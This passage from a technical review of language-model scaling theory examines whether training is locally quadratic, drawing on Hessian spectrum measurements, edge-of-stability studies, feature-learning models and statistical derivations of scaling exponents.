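Independent measurements of curvature give the fit some support. In a different language model, with 150 million parameters, Meterez and colleagues found that the flat end of the Hessian's spectrum falls with an exponent of about 0.65, close to the fitted q of 0.59. For the Gauss-Newton matrix, which suits the model better, the exponent is about 0.96. The source exponent they measured is well below 1 for both matrices, compared with the fitted 1.12. But they measured it at the end of training, when most of the loss in the steep modes was already gone, so a lower value is expected.

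*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a similar formula without any curvature. It assumes that a network learns separate skills, and that either its size or its data limits how many. The formula, SoftQ, has five parameters, like Chinchilla's, but it lets the value of extra data grow with model size, as the NQS does. In experiments with limited data, the loss gap between smaller and larger datasets widened as models grew, whereas the Chinchilla formula predicts a constant gap.

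The NQS's success at long range is therefore evidence for an idea that both theories share, that there is a long list of things to learn and that model size and training each limit how many are learned. It is weaker evidence that these things are modes of a quadratic. The LayerNorm correction is the only part that Li and Maddison tested by removing it. Fitting the NQS without its variance term, or with a bias that does not depend on model size, would show which part of the mechanism improves the extrapolation.

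## Is language-model training locally quadratic?

A quadratic can predict the final loss of a training run without describing what happens during it. Sham Kakade of Harvard made a broad case for quadratics in July 2026, in an invited lecture at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. According to the lecture's abstract (ICML, *How Far Can Quadratics Take Us?*), a simple quadratic model "can accurately predict much of this large-scale optimization behavior". *Kempner Institute Co-Director’s ICML Plenary Showcases Broad Science-of-Pretraining Effort* (Lang, 2026) quotes him as saying that "it tells you which run will win, and by how much".

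The lecture drew on results that earlier sections covered: critical batch sizes, Seesaw, schedules without a fixed end, and the limits of momentum. These results support predictions of which run will win better than predictions of the margin. The predicted exponents are often wrong, as with the critical batch size.

None of those results shows that a network behaves like a quadratic from one step to the next. Kakade addressed that question in a follow-up talk at the same conference, *How far does Taylor's Theorem take us in deep learning?* The experiments come from *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* by Meterez and colleagues, including Kakade.

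### Replacing the network with an approximation

Meterez and colleagues trained a transformer with 150 million parameters (168 million with its embedding layers) on 3 billion tokens of web text. They used Adam with a cosine schedule and batches of 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences, and tuned the learning rate for each batch size. They saved a checkpoint after every tenth of training and continued from each one in two artificial ways.

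In the first, they replaced the network with its linear approximation around the checkpoint but kept the usual logarithmic loss. In the second, they also expanded this loss to second order, which gives a true quadratic with the Gauss-Newton matrix as its curvature. The optimiser and the schedule continued as in the original run. They measured the loss by putting the resulting parameters back into the real network.

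Each continuation lasted for a tenth of the training budget. The table shows how long the predicted fall in the loss stayed within 10% of the real one, as a percentage of the whole run:

| Batch size | Approximation | From 10% | From 30% | From 50% | From 70% | From 80% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | linearised network | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
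| 64 | linearised network | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| 64 | quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | linearised network | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| 1,024 | quadratic | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

Late in training, a single fixed quadratic predicts the loss over long windows. At a batch size of one, the window is 9% of training, or more than 260,000 steps. But in the first half of training, the quadratic fails almost immediately at batch sizes of 1 and 64.

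The linearised network usually stays accurate for longer than the quadratic, so part of the quadratic's error comes from the loss function rather than the network. The logarithmic loss is close to quadratic only while the predicted probabilities change little. This error matters for the theory because only the quadratic separates into independent modes.

Much of the improvement late in training may come from the learning-rate schedule. Any smooth function looks quadratic if the parameters hardly move, and by 90% of the run the cosine schedule has reduced the learning rate to about 13% of its peak. The learning rates in the last 10% of the run add up to about a fifth of the total between 50% and 60%.

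Experiments with a constant learning rate support the same conclusion. When Meterez and colleagues repeated the test on runs with a constant rate and averaged parameters, the approximations matched very poorly. Yet a constant rate with averaging is one of the schedules the same group had derived from quadratics, and it worked about as well as tuned cosine decay. The quadratic led to a good schedule even though it describes these runs poorly over short stretches, so its successes elsewhere may not depend on local accuracy either.

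Even perfect agreement in every window would not justify using one quadratic for a whole run, because each window starts from a new expansion. The authors describe training as a chain of local quadratic problems. It therefore matters for the scaling theory whether successive quadratics have similar curvatures.

### Measuring millions of curvatures

The Hessian of this network has 168 million rows and as many columns, which is far too large to store. But a computer can multiply it by a vector v without storing it. One way is to compare the gradients at two nearby points:

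$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon v)-\nabla L(\theta-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}$$

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, used this formula on language models with up to 100 billion parameters.

The Lanczos method needs nothing but such products. It starts from a vector v of length 1, multiplies by H again and again, and keeps only the part of each result that is perpendicular to all the earlier directions. After m steps, it has reduced H to a small m × m matrix, whose eigenvalues are easy to compute. Each of these m values ϑ comes with a weight ω, and together they satisfy

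$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} (v\cdot u_n)^2\,\lambda_n^{\,k} \;=\; \sum_{j=1}^{m}\omega_j\,\vartheta_j^{\,k} \qquad \text{for } k = 0, 1, \dots, 2m-1$$

where the u are the eigenvectors of H and the λ its eigenvalues. A few representative values thus replace the whole spectrum. The survey *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) explains that this is a form of Gaussian quadrature, the classical technique of approximating an integral with a small number of well-chosen points.

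A random v overlaps about equally with all the eigenvectors, so a value with a weight of 0.001 represents about 168,000 of the 168 million eigenvalues. Adding up the weights, starting from the largest value, gives the approximate rank of each curvature, and plotting curvature against rank shows whether it follows a power law. The usual procedure averages over several random vectors, but Meterez and colleagues found that one was enough because each value in the flat part of the spectrum represents a large block of eigenvalues.

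Every multiplication stretches the vector most along the steep directions, so the steepest curvatures emerge first. As a rule of thumb, m steps resolve curvatures down to 1/m² of the largest. Earlier measurements on large language models stopped after 10 to 20 steps, which resolves curvatures a few hundred times smaller than the largest. Meterez and colleagues took 1,200 steps, extending the range to a factor of about 1.4 million. Rounding errors ruin the basic method after about 100 steps, so the team corrected each new direction against all the earlier ones. This required storing all 1,200 directions, about 750 gigabytes spread over 16 processors. On artificial spectra with known eigenvalues, the estimates were accurate even for very flat modes.

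### A head and a tail

The measured spectrum often has a separate head of steep modes, roughly as many as there are tokens in the vocabulary (8,192 here). Their eigenvectors lie mostly in the unembedding layer, which turns the network's internal state into a score for each possible token. At a batch size of 1,024, the head disappears once the curvatures include Adam's rescaling. Meterez and colleagues suggest that Adam can divide these curvatures out completely with large batches, but divides only by their square roots with small ones.

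The tail follows a power law. Its eigenvectors are spread over all types of layers, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in each. The capacity exponent q is about 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and about 0.65 for the Hessian. For the Gauss-Newton matrix, the curves for all three batch sizes, with or without Adam's rescaling, differ only by a constant factor from about the 100,000th to the 10-millionth mode.

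The measurements show that Adam changes the head but not the slope of the tail. This contradicts a common idealisation, used in the 2019 analysis of optimisers, that treats preconditioning as division by a power of the Hessian. Such division would lower q. If Adam divided by the square root of the curvature everywhere, for example, an exponent of 0.96 would drop to 0.48. Because the slope of the tail doesn't change, Adam's advantage over SGD in language models may come mostly from the head, and results for SGD that depend only on that slope may carry over to Adam.

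The Gauss-Newton exponent of 0.96 is close to the value implied by the refitted Chinchilla formula, q ≈ 0.95, and would make the compute-optimal model size grow as C^0.51. The Hessian, which fits the theory less well, would give C^0.61.

The spectra also changed little between the middle and the end of training, which supports assuming a fixed distribution of curvatures for the second half of a run. The directions of the modes could still change while their curvatures stay the same.

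### The missing power law in the loss

The theory also needs the source exponent p, which sets how fast the learnable loss falls across modes. On a quadratic, the loss that remains in mode n follows from the gradient:

$$L_n = \frac{(u_n\cdot\nabla L)^2}{2\lambda_n}$$

Starting the Lanczos method from the gradient instead of a random vector gives an estimate of the numerator. Meterez and colleagues did this at the end of training and found p between 0.1 and 0.2 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the Hessian.

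The theory requires p to be above 1, because otherwise the flat modes hold nearly all the loss. If p were 0.15 across the whole spectrum, the steepest 1% of modes would hold only about 2% of the remaining loss. In the phase diagram of Paquette and colleagues, α + β equals p/2, so the Gauss-Newton measurements imply that α + β is between 0.05 and 0.1. Those values are well inside the region without a power law, where α + β is below ½.

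Meterez and colleagues take the measurement at face value. With p below 1, they argue, training behaves like a problem with a finite number of dimensions. The bias falls exponentially once the run has lasted about N^q steps. Gradient noise then dominates, and with averaged parameters its contribution to the loss falls in inverse proportion to the length of the run. To check this, they fitted their tuned runs with

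$$L(D) = L_* + \frac{A}{D^{c}}$$

where D is the number of tokens. With a shared L* of about 2.502, the exponent c was close to 1 for nearly all runs, as expected if noise dominates.

The bias probably did not vanish in runs this short. The resolved spectrum covers about six orders of magnitude. With a momentum factor of 0.9, the product of learning rate and steepest curvature can be at most 38. At that limit, a mode a million times flatter than the steepest would need about 13,000 steps for its loss to fall to 37% of its initial value. The run with batches of 1,024 sequences took about 2,900 steps. A mode this flat would keep most of its loss during the run, and a fit would count that loss as part of L*. The 1/D decay may therefore describe only the modes steep enough for their loss to decay substantially during the run. The fitted exponent also depends on the value of L*.

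### What a trained checkpoint can reveal

The theory's p describes the start of training, and a measurement at the end should come out lower, because the steep modes have already lost most of their share. For a fixed quadratic without noise, the exponent that one would measure near mode n is

$$p - q\left(\frac{n^*}{n}\right)^{q}$$

where n* is the boundary between the learned and unlearned modes. With the values from the refitted Chinchilla formula, p = 1.35 and q = 0.95, the measured exponent would be 0.40 at the boundary, 0.86 at twice that mode number and 1.24 at ten times. A reading of 0.15 is thus possible near the boundary even if the true value is above 1. This can't explain a low exponent over a long stretch of the tail, though.

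Noise could explain this result. When the learning rate decays or the parameters are averaged, noise leaves roughly the same loss, about 1/D, in every learned mode, as in the regression results of earlier sections. An exponent measured across these modes would therefore be close to zero. Such a measurement would be consistent with noise dominating at the end of training, but it could not be used to infer the source exponent at the start.

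The measurement itself may add noise of the same kind, because a gradient averaged over S tokens contains a random error. If the covariance of per-token gradient noise matches the Gauss-Newton matrix, as theory predicts for a well-trained model, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ has variance λ/S. Dividing this by 2λ gives every mode the same spurious loss of 1/(2S). Sampling error alone would then produce p = 0 for the Gauss-Newton matrix. For the Hessian, whose eigenvalues fall more slowly, it would produce p of about 0.31 if both matrices rank the modes in the same order. Both values are close to what Meterez and colleagues found.

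The error could be large. The products with the Hessian were computed on 10 million tokens. If the gradient came from a sample of that size, the spurious loss in all 168 million modes would total about 8.4, more than the model's entire loss. The Gauss-Newton eigenvalues did not change significantly when measured again with 100 million tokens, but eigenvalues are much less sensitive to this error. Measuring p with gradients from larger and larger samples would show whether the result is real.

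The measured q is therefore much better supported than the measured p, and it is too early to place language models in the region without a power law.

### The edge of stability

A fixed quadratic has constant curvature, which sets a fixed limit on the learning rate γ. Gradient descent stops converging when the steepest curvature reaches 2/γ. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues reported that when neural networks are trained with exact gradients, the steepest curvature instead rises to about 2/γ, then stays near that value while the loss continues to fall. They called this the edge of stability. Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, extend the analysis to other methods, including spectral gradient descent, a close relative of Muon.

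With small batches, gradient noise lowers the limit, so it no longer depends only on the steepest curvature. A blog post from MIT's Poggio Lab adds that an oscillating loss doesn't show that training is at the edge of stability, because the loss of SGD always oscillates.

To find the edge, Meterez and colleagues built the quadratic around a checkpoint, froze Adam's rescaling, and trained on the quadratic for up to a tenth of the original token budget. They scaled the learning rate and the batch size separately, by factors from ¼ to 4. They ran every combination ten times, with the data in a different order each time, and counted a run as diverged if its loss reached 100.

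Changing both the learning rate and the batch size shows what causes an instability. If doubling the learning rate makes the run diverge, and doubling the batch size as well makes it stable again, noise was the cause, because the larger batch restores the original ratio γ/B. If the larger batch doesn't help, the steepest curvature was the cause.

At batch sizes of 1 and 64, the boundary between stable and unstable settings followed a constant ratio of learning rate to batch size (γ/B), so noise limited stability. At a batch size of 1,024, the boundary followed a constant learning rate. Most of training took place within a factor of two of the boundary. The quadratic sometimes diverged at the actual run's settings, but it was always stable at half the learning rate.

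In a few cases, Meterez and colleagues found that a stable setting became unstable when they halved both the learning rate and the batch size. The theory of average squared errors rules this out. They conclude that a typical run can be stable at the original setting even though the average over all runs is not, as in their example with two training examples.

If a token has not appeared for a long time, Adam's running estimate of the size of its gradient falls to nearly zero. The test freezes this estimate, so when the token returns, an ordinary gradient produces an enormous step. Nearly all settings diverged for this reason until the researchers removed the 1% of sequences with the most extreme rescaled curvature. Some such correction is reasonable because Adam keeps updating its estimate in real training, but the limits they found apply to the data that remained and may not hold there.

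As the cosine schedule lowers the learning rate, the runs leave the edge and the curvature begins to rise again. This may help explain why the quadratic predicted late training so well under cosine decay. Runs with a constant rate stay near the edge, where small errors in the approximation can grow. Meterez and colleagues suspect that this is why the quadratic predicted those runs so poorly.

### Negative curvature

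Cai and colleagues (2026) reached partly different conclusions in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, after examining more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs. The full version, from October 2026, covers models with 43 million to 787 million parameters, while the abstract of an earlier workshop version mentions models with up to 1.7 billion.

The quadratic model used the Hessian itself instead of the Gauss-Newton matrix, and the Hessian had negative eigenvalues throughout training. Along a direction with curvature −|λ|, each step of gradient descent with learning rate γ multiplies the distance from the quadratic's stationary point by 1 + γ|λ|. The quadratic model therefore diverges, while the real network keeps training normally. Lowering the learning rate only delays the divergence. The negative curvature was usually less than a tenth as large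 as the largest positive curvature, but for plain gradient descent at the edge of stability, a negative curvature 9% as large would multiply an error by 1.18 per step, or about 4,000-fold in 50 steps.

Cai and colleagues call this the edge of convexity. It means that the full second-order expansion, the most literal reading of "locally quadratic", fails at any learning rate. Meterez and colleagues avoid the problem by using the Gauss-Newton matrix. Their quadratic is accurate late in training, which suggests that the part of the Hessian it leaves out has little effect on the loss over those stretches, even though including that part would make the quadratic unstable.

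Measuring negative curvature on a single batch exaggerates it, because each batch has its own strongly negative directions, which have almost nothing in common with those of other batches and largely cancel in the average. Cai and colleagues instead drew a new batch for every Hessian-vector multiplication. They added a constant to all curvatures and searched for the smallest constant that stopped the vector from growing, which gives the size of the most negative eigenvalue.

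The two groups disagree about that size. After Adam's rescaling, Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues as large as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and much larger at 1,024. The negative eigenvalues come almost entirely from one type of weight matrix. Meterez and colleagues suspect the cause is neurons that are nearly always inactive, which would produce the same near-zero estimates in Adam as rare tokens do. Cai and colleagues removed sequences with rare tokens before measuring and trained with weight decay, which the other group did not use. Either difference could contribute to the disagreement, but nobody has tested this.

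### How long should a stability test last?

To look for the edge of stability, Cai and colleagues cancelled the negative curvature by adding a constant to all curvatures. They then simulated training on the resulting quadratic with learning rates somewhat above and below the real one. They counted a checkpoint as at the edge if the lowest rate that caused divergence was within 10% of the real rate.

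With low to moderate peak learning rates, this was true of more than half of the checkpoints in each of the three larger models. The measured limit also changed when the learning rate did. In one set of runs, the learning rate dropped to 70% of its peak during training. Training then returned to the edge at 26 of the 36 later checkpoints when the peak rate was high, but at none of them when it was lowest. Very high rates took training far beyond the edge. At a peak of 0.04, the estimated limit was on average about a tenth of the rate in use, and the final loss was worse.

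But the edge disappeared at small batch sizes. After the early part of training, the simulations for the 43-million-parameter model with 256 sequences per batch were stable at every learning rate tested. Meterez and colleagues, by contrast, found that training stayed near the edge even with a single sequence per batch.

They blame the length of the simulations. Cai and colleagues ran theirs for 50 steps, or 25 for the larger models. At a batch size of 256, 50 steps use about 13 million tokens. Meterez and colleagues used up to 300 million tokens in their tests, which is about 4,600 steps at a batch size of 64. An error that grows by 1% per step grows only 1.6-fold in 50 steps, but by a factor of nearly 10²⁰ in 4,600. Instabilities at small batch sizes tend to grow slowly like this, because the learning rate is lower and each step changes little. Cai and colleagues count a simulation as diverged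 only when the parameters have moved a distance of 100,000, so they would miss a slow instability.

The October version of their paper bounds the error from stopping early. In an idealised form of their test, this error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps. The bound does not show that 50 steps are enough at small batch sizes, and the objection seems right for the quadratic.

Long simulations can also continue after the quadratic has stopped predicting the real loss. Halfway through training at a batch size of 64, this happened almost immediately, yet the stability test continued on the quadratic for up to a tenth of the run. An instability that takes thousands of steps to develop in the quadratic may never develop in the network, because the network's curvature changes in the meantime. The simulations also hold the rescaling and learning rate fixed, although both change during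 real training, and this is easier to justify over a short simulation.

The choice of learning rates may also contribute to the disagreement. Meterez and colleagues searched for the best rate at each batch size, whereas Cai and colleagues started from one rate at a batch size of 512 and scaled it with the square root of the batch size. If the scaled rate at 256 was lower than the best one, training there would be further from the edge for a reason unrelated to the length of the test. Repeating the simulations at 256 sequences with a tuned rate and 300 million tokens would distinguish between the two explanations.

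## What does a model with fixed features leave out?

In a noisy quadratic model, the modes and their curvatures are fixed before training starts. But training a neural network changes its features, which the inner layers compute from the input and the output layer combines into a prediction. Meterez and colleagues avoid this problem by using a new local quadratic at every checkpoint, but a theory of scaling has to cover the whole run.

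### When learned features change the exponent

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, let SGD train the features of the random-features model as well. The prediction is

$$f(x) = \frac1N\, w\cdot A\,\psi(x)$$

where ψ(x) lists the modes of an infinitely wide network at initialisation, the matrix A mixes them into N features, and w weights the features. With A frozen, this is the random-features model. Here SGD updates both w and A, with a learning rate for A that is ρ times the one for w. An extra factor in the update keeps the features within the span of the N initial ones. Without it, a single feature could turn into the whole target, and model size would not matter. Training can therefore strengthen useful combinations of the initial features but never add new ones.

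How this affects the loss exponent depends on whether p is below q + 1. To represent the target exactly, the model needs a squared weight of n^(q−p) on mode n. If p is above q + 1, the squared weights have a finite sum and the weights settle. If p is below q + 1, the sum is infinite, and the weights keep growing as training reaches flatter modes. This growth speeds up learning because the gradient of A is proportional to w.

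Suppose the loss falls as K^(−χ). The speed of learning then grows as K^(1−χ), so K steps achieve as much as K^(2−χ) steps with fixed features. Putting this into the fixed-feature law gives an equation for χ:

$$\chi = (2-\chi)\,\frac{p-1}{q} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \chi = \frac{2(p-1)}{p+q-1}$$

Bordelon and colleagues call tasks with p below q + 1 hard, which is a wider class than the hard tasks of the schedule theory, where p is below q. When p is close to 1, feature learning nearly doubles the exponent. When p is above q + 1, feature learning leaves the exponent at (p−1)/q but can lower the loss by a constant factor.

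For p = 1.5 and q = 2, the exponent for training time rises from 0.25 to 0.40. Ignoring constants, learning the first 100 modes takes about 320 steps instead of 10,000. If A trains 100 times more slowly than w, the higher exponent appears only after roughly 2,000 steps.

The exponent for model size does not change, because the features stay within their initial span. On hard tasks, the best split of compute therefore becomes

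$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\frac{2}{p+q+1}}, \qquad L_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{-\frac{2(p-1)}{p+q+1}}$$

The best model size now depends on p, which it did not with fixed features. In the example, when compute grows a thousandfold, the best model size grows by a factor of 22 instead of 10, and the loss falls by a factor of 4.6 instead of 3.2. For q above 1, the hard tasks are those in Phase Ia of the phase diagram. The compute-optimal exponents in Phases II and III do not change.

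Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula for χ by training four-layer networks to fit functions on a circle. The modes are sine waves, so the activation function sets q and the target's frequencies set p. With the usual ReLU activation, q is 2. The measured exponents matched the prediction on both sides of p = q + 1.

Networks trained on a million synthetic handwritten digits followed the new exponent, but a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-5M followed it only at first. Its loss later fell faster than predicted. With the earlier estimates for such a network, p ≈ 1.15 and q ≈ 2.0, feature learning should raise the time exponent from 0.075 to 0.14, which is apparently still too low. Real networks may learn features outside the span of their initial features, which this model doesn't allow.

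The theory also predicts that changing the features never changes the ranking of architectures, since χ rises whenever (p−1)/q does. If so, researchers could compare architectures with less compute by using their linear approximations, though Bordelon and colleagues say this needs much more testing. The effect on the ranking of optimisers is less clear. Ramani and Jain note that feature learning could widen the gaps they found between optimisers, or narrow them by making the curvatures more equal.

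For language models, the formula allows two values of q for the same fitted loss exponents. The two exponents from the refitted Chinchilla formula give q ≈ 0.95 if features are fixed and about 1.55 if they are learned. The measured curvatures give q near 0.96, which fits fixed features better, because feature learning in this theory speeds up all modes equally and should leave q unchanged. However, that measurement comes from a different model trained with Adam.

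### Could the features settle early?

One defense of the quadratic model is that features change mostly at the start of training and then leave a nearly fixed problem. Fixed quadratics do predict the loss much better late in training than early. Meterez and colleagues also cite studies of the "after kernel", the linear approximation around a trained network, which describes fine-tuning more accurately than the approximation around the initial weights.

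However, the exponents may differ from the fixed-feature ones even if features hardly change late in training. Every estimate of p and q for language models so far puts p below q + 1, where the theory of Bordelon and colleagues predicts that learning keeps accelerating. With χ = 0.37, the speed of learning would grow by 55% between 10% and 20% of the run, but by only 7% over the last 10%. A fixed quadratic that left out this 7% could still look accurate, but the growth over the whole run would change the exponent.

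Phase retrieval is a simple problem in which a nonlinear model ends up as a fixed quadratic. The task is to recover a vector w* from measurements of the form (x·w*)², which hide the sign of x·w*. *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence* (Braun, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) solved it for gradient descent with exact gradients and very small steps, on inputs whose variances fall as n^(−q) with q above 1.

A random starting vector in d dimensions has almost no overlap with w*. The overlap grows exponentially, so it becomes substantial after a time of order log d, or sooner if q is large. It then approaches its final value slowly. For q = 2, halving the remaining gap could take up to 16 times as long, according to the upper bound. In the last phase, each weight relaxes exponentially at a rate proportional to its variance, as in a quadratic. The number of learned directions grows as the time to the power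 1/q, as with fixed features.

Braun and colleagues measured the average squared error of the weights, which counts flat directions as much as steep ones. Most of the d directions are flat, so this error stays near its initial level until a time of order d^q.

### A quadratic network is not a quadratic loss

Phase retrieval belongs to a family of models whose output is quadratic in the weights. Squaring the error then gives a loss of the fourth degree, which behaves very differently from a bowl. The smallest example is

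$$L(w) = \tfrac14\,(w^2-1)^2$$

At w = 0, the loss has zero slope and negative curvature. Gradient descent in continuous time, started from w = 0.001, lowers the loss by only 2% in the first 4.6 units of time, then removes nearly all the rest in the next 4.3. In a quadratic, by contrast, the loss from each mode falls fastest at the start.

Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, proved that many such sudden drops can add up to a power law. Their target is a sum of squared projections of the input onto unknown perpendicular directions, and the n-th direction has the coefficient n^(−a). A two-layer network with squared activations has to find these directions. It learns the n-th one abruptly, at a time proportional to n^a, and this removes a loss proportional to n^(−2a). For a above ½, with time t and a network of N_w neurons, the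 sum is of order

$$t^{-\frac{2a-1}{a}} + N_w^{-(2a-1)}$$

This is the fixed-feature law with p = 2a and with a in place of q. In a simulation with 3,200 inputs, 2,400 target directions and a = 1, the loss fell as a power law in compute. There is no power law when a is below ½, just as when p is below 1.

The inputs in this model have the same variance in every direction, so the power law in learning speed comes entirely from the target. A linear model on fixed quadratic features would need about d² examples, where d is the number of inputs, because there are about d²/2 such features and all have the same curvature. The quadratic network needs only about d, up to logarithms. With 3,200 inputs, that is a few thousand examples instead of about ten million. (The proof for SGD keeps the weight vectors perpendicular during training and adds a final fitting step.)

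*Neural Quadratic Forms*, from August 2026, aims to cover sudden learning and power laws with one model for many architectures. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, start from the fact that swapping two hidden units of a layer, together with their weights, leaves its output unchanged. For smooth layers with weights near zero, and under a mild condition on the gradients, this symmetry forces the output into the form

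$$f_x(W) \approx f_x(0) + \mathrm{Tr}\left[W W^{\top} A(x)\right]$$

where the columns of W hold the weights of the individual units. The architecture enters only through the matrix A(x), which anyone can calculate before training. In an attention layer, for example, only the value and output weights appear at this order.

If the matrices A(x) for all inputs share the same eigenvectors, the strengths of the modes obey the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for competing species. If the modes also don't interact, the strength of each follows an S-shaped curve. A mode with growth rate r and initial strength ε rises sharply at about time ln(1/ε)/r. If ε is one millionth, modes with growth rates 1 and ½ rise at about times 14 and 28. A smaller ε lengthens the plateau in the loss between these rises. With many modes, the drops in the loss merge into a power law in time.

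In a fixed-feature model, the learning speed of a mode is its curvature. Here it is the correlation of the mode with the target, which is proportional to the square root of curvature times initial loss. If these fall as n^(−q) and n^(−p), the speed falls as n^(−(p+q)/2). The table compares the resulting exponents, with numbers for p = 1.5 and q = 2:

| Model | Exponent for training time | Example |
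|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | (p−1)/q | 0.25 |
| Learned features that share weights, p below q + 1 | 2(p−1)/(p+q−1) | 0.40 |
| Separate weights for each mode, starting near zero | 2(p−1)/(p+q) | 0.29 |

With q = 0, the last formula gives the result of Ben Arous and colleagues. The formula's exponent is better than the fixed-feature exponent only if p is below q. For easier targets, starting near zero makes the exponent worse, because modes that contribute little to the target grow very slowly.

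Ziyin and colleagues confirmed their exponent in a network built from sine waves with power-law strengths. An ordinary network trained on the raw input did not show a power law. The approximation tracked several types of layers closely when the initial weights were small but failed when they were 20 times larger. It gives no law for model size or compute. Nearly all language models have normalisation layers, which need separate treatment. The approximation therefore explains how plateaus and a power law can come from the same equations, but not yet why language models scale as they do.

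### Where do p and q come from?

All these models assume a power law, in either the curvatures or the target. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the exponent for data from two measurable properties of text. The derivation applies when the amount of data is the only limit.

The first property is how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance. Between tokens n positions apart, their strength falls as n^(−h). In a dataset of D tokens, random sampling noise is of order 1/√D and hides any weaker correlation. A model can therefore use context only up to a distance of about

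$$n^* = D^{1/(2h)}$$

The second property is how much a longer context helps. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, falls towards its limit as n^(−g). If a model learns quickly to use all the context within its reach, the remaining loss is the uncertainty at distance n*, and

$$L(D) - E \propto D^{-g/(2h)}$$

| Text | g | h | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (synthetic children's stories) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
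| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, ten times the data lets a model use about 3.7 times as much context and lowers the reducible loss by 35%.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on both texts and Llama-style models on TinyStories. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions, within the uncertainties, over most of the range. The team also measured a separate loss curve for each context length, and these curves nearly coincided after rescaling by the two measured exponents. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the loss approached its limit faster than the overall loss fell, as the assumption of fast learning requires.

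The prediction has no adjustable constants, but it does depend on trained language models. The team estimated g from their losses because counting all contexts of a given length is impossible. Several architectures gave consistent values of g. The rescaling also treats the irreducible loss as zero, which tends to make exponents smaller, so the exponents here are not directly comparable with the 0.37 in the refitted Chinchilla formula. The usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens.

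The argument has the same structure as the quadratic theory, with context lengths in place of modes. Extending the context from n − 1 to n tokens reduces the loss by an amount proportional to n^(−(g+1)), and learning to use the longer context takes n^(2h) tokens of data. For TinyStories, this corresponds to p = 1.33 and q = 1.76, though q now describes the data required instead of the curvature. The number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, so Cagnetta and colleagues expect models with fixed features to learn far too slowly within the usable context. If they are right, a quadratic model can reproduce a language model's exponent but not explain it.

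The two power laws in text still need an explanation. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that they come from the hierarchy of language, in which words form phrases and phrases form sentences. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) trained a hierarchical model of text whose context length and capacity they could set separately. They used it to generate simplified versions of TinyStories and trained small transformers on them. The best learning rate for these transformers rose steadily with the complexity of the text.

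To account for this, Das and colleagues used a simplified hierarchy in a small quadratic model. Each level summarises twice as many tokens as the one below and is weaker by a fixed factor, so strength falls as a power law in context length. The best learning rate for one step on this quadratic rises with context length and capacity, as in the experiments. They stress that they do not claim the model explains what causes the drift, and they do not derive loss exponents from it.

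### A sudden slowdown

In language models, the loss curve bends early in training. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, found that on log-log axes it follows one straight line, slows abruptly, and then follows a much flatter one. They trained models with 14 to 472 million parameters and also examined two larger public models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B:

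| Model | Loss at the slowdown | Step | Second slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 4.05 | 5,900 | 0.013 |
| 144 million | 3.25 | 6,000 | 0.023 |
| 472 million | 3.16 | 4,600 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-1B | 2.86 | 3,700 | 0.034 |
| OLMo-7B | 2.64 | 4,600 | 0.053 |

According to their fitted formula, the smaller models slow down 2% to 3% of the way through the run. Larger models slow down at a lower loss and improve faster afterwards.

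Mircea and colleagues attribute the slowdown to "zero-sum learning", in which the gradients of different tokens increasingly oppose each other, so that improving some predictions worsens others. Around the slowdown, the share of the individual changes in loss that cancel out rose from 50% to 95%, which reduced progress tenfold. The average size of those changes fell by a factor of only 1.5.

The gradients of individual examples also oppose each other in a quadratic model. At the minimum of a regression with noisy labels, they are far from zero but cancel exactly. The opposition could therefore be a sign that the model has learned most of what is quick to learn, rather than a separate cause of the slowdown.

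Independent modes with a single power-law spectrum cannot slow down this abruptly. Together, the two factors reduce the improvement per doubling of training steps about 15-fold. With independent modes and a time exponent of 0.37, a reduction that large would take roughly 1,600 times as many steps, whereas Mircea and colleagues place the whole slowdown between about steps 4,000 and 8,000. Adding a constant floor to the loss flattens the curve on log-log axes but doesn't change the improvement per doubling. The distorted features of the random-features model produce a second, flatter slope, but only when p is above q + 1.

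A spectrum with two parts could produce both the fast and slow parts of the loss curve. If a group of steep modes holds much of the loss and the model finishes learning them at about the same time, the loss drops quickly and then follows the slower power law of the remaining modes. Meterez and colleagues measured a head of steep modes that could be such a group, but nobody has checked whether learning these modes accounts for the fast part of the curve.

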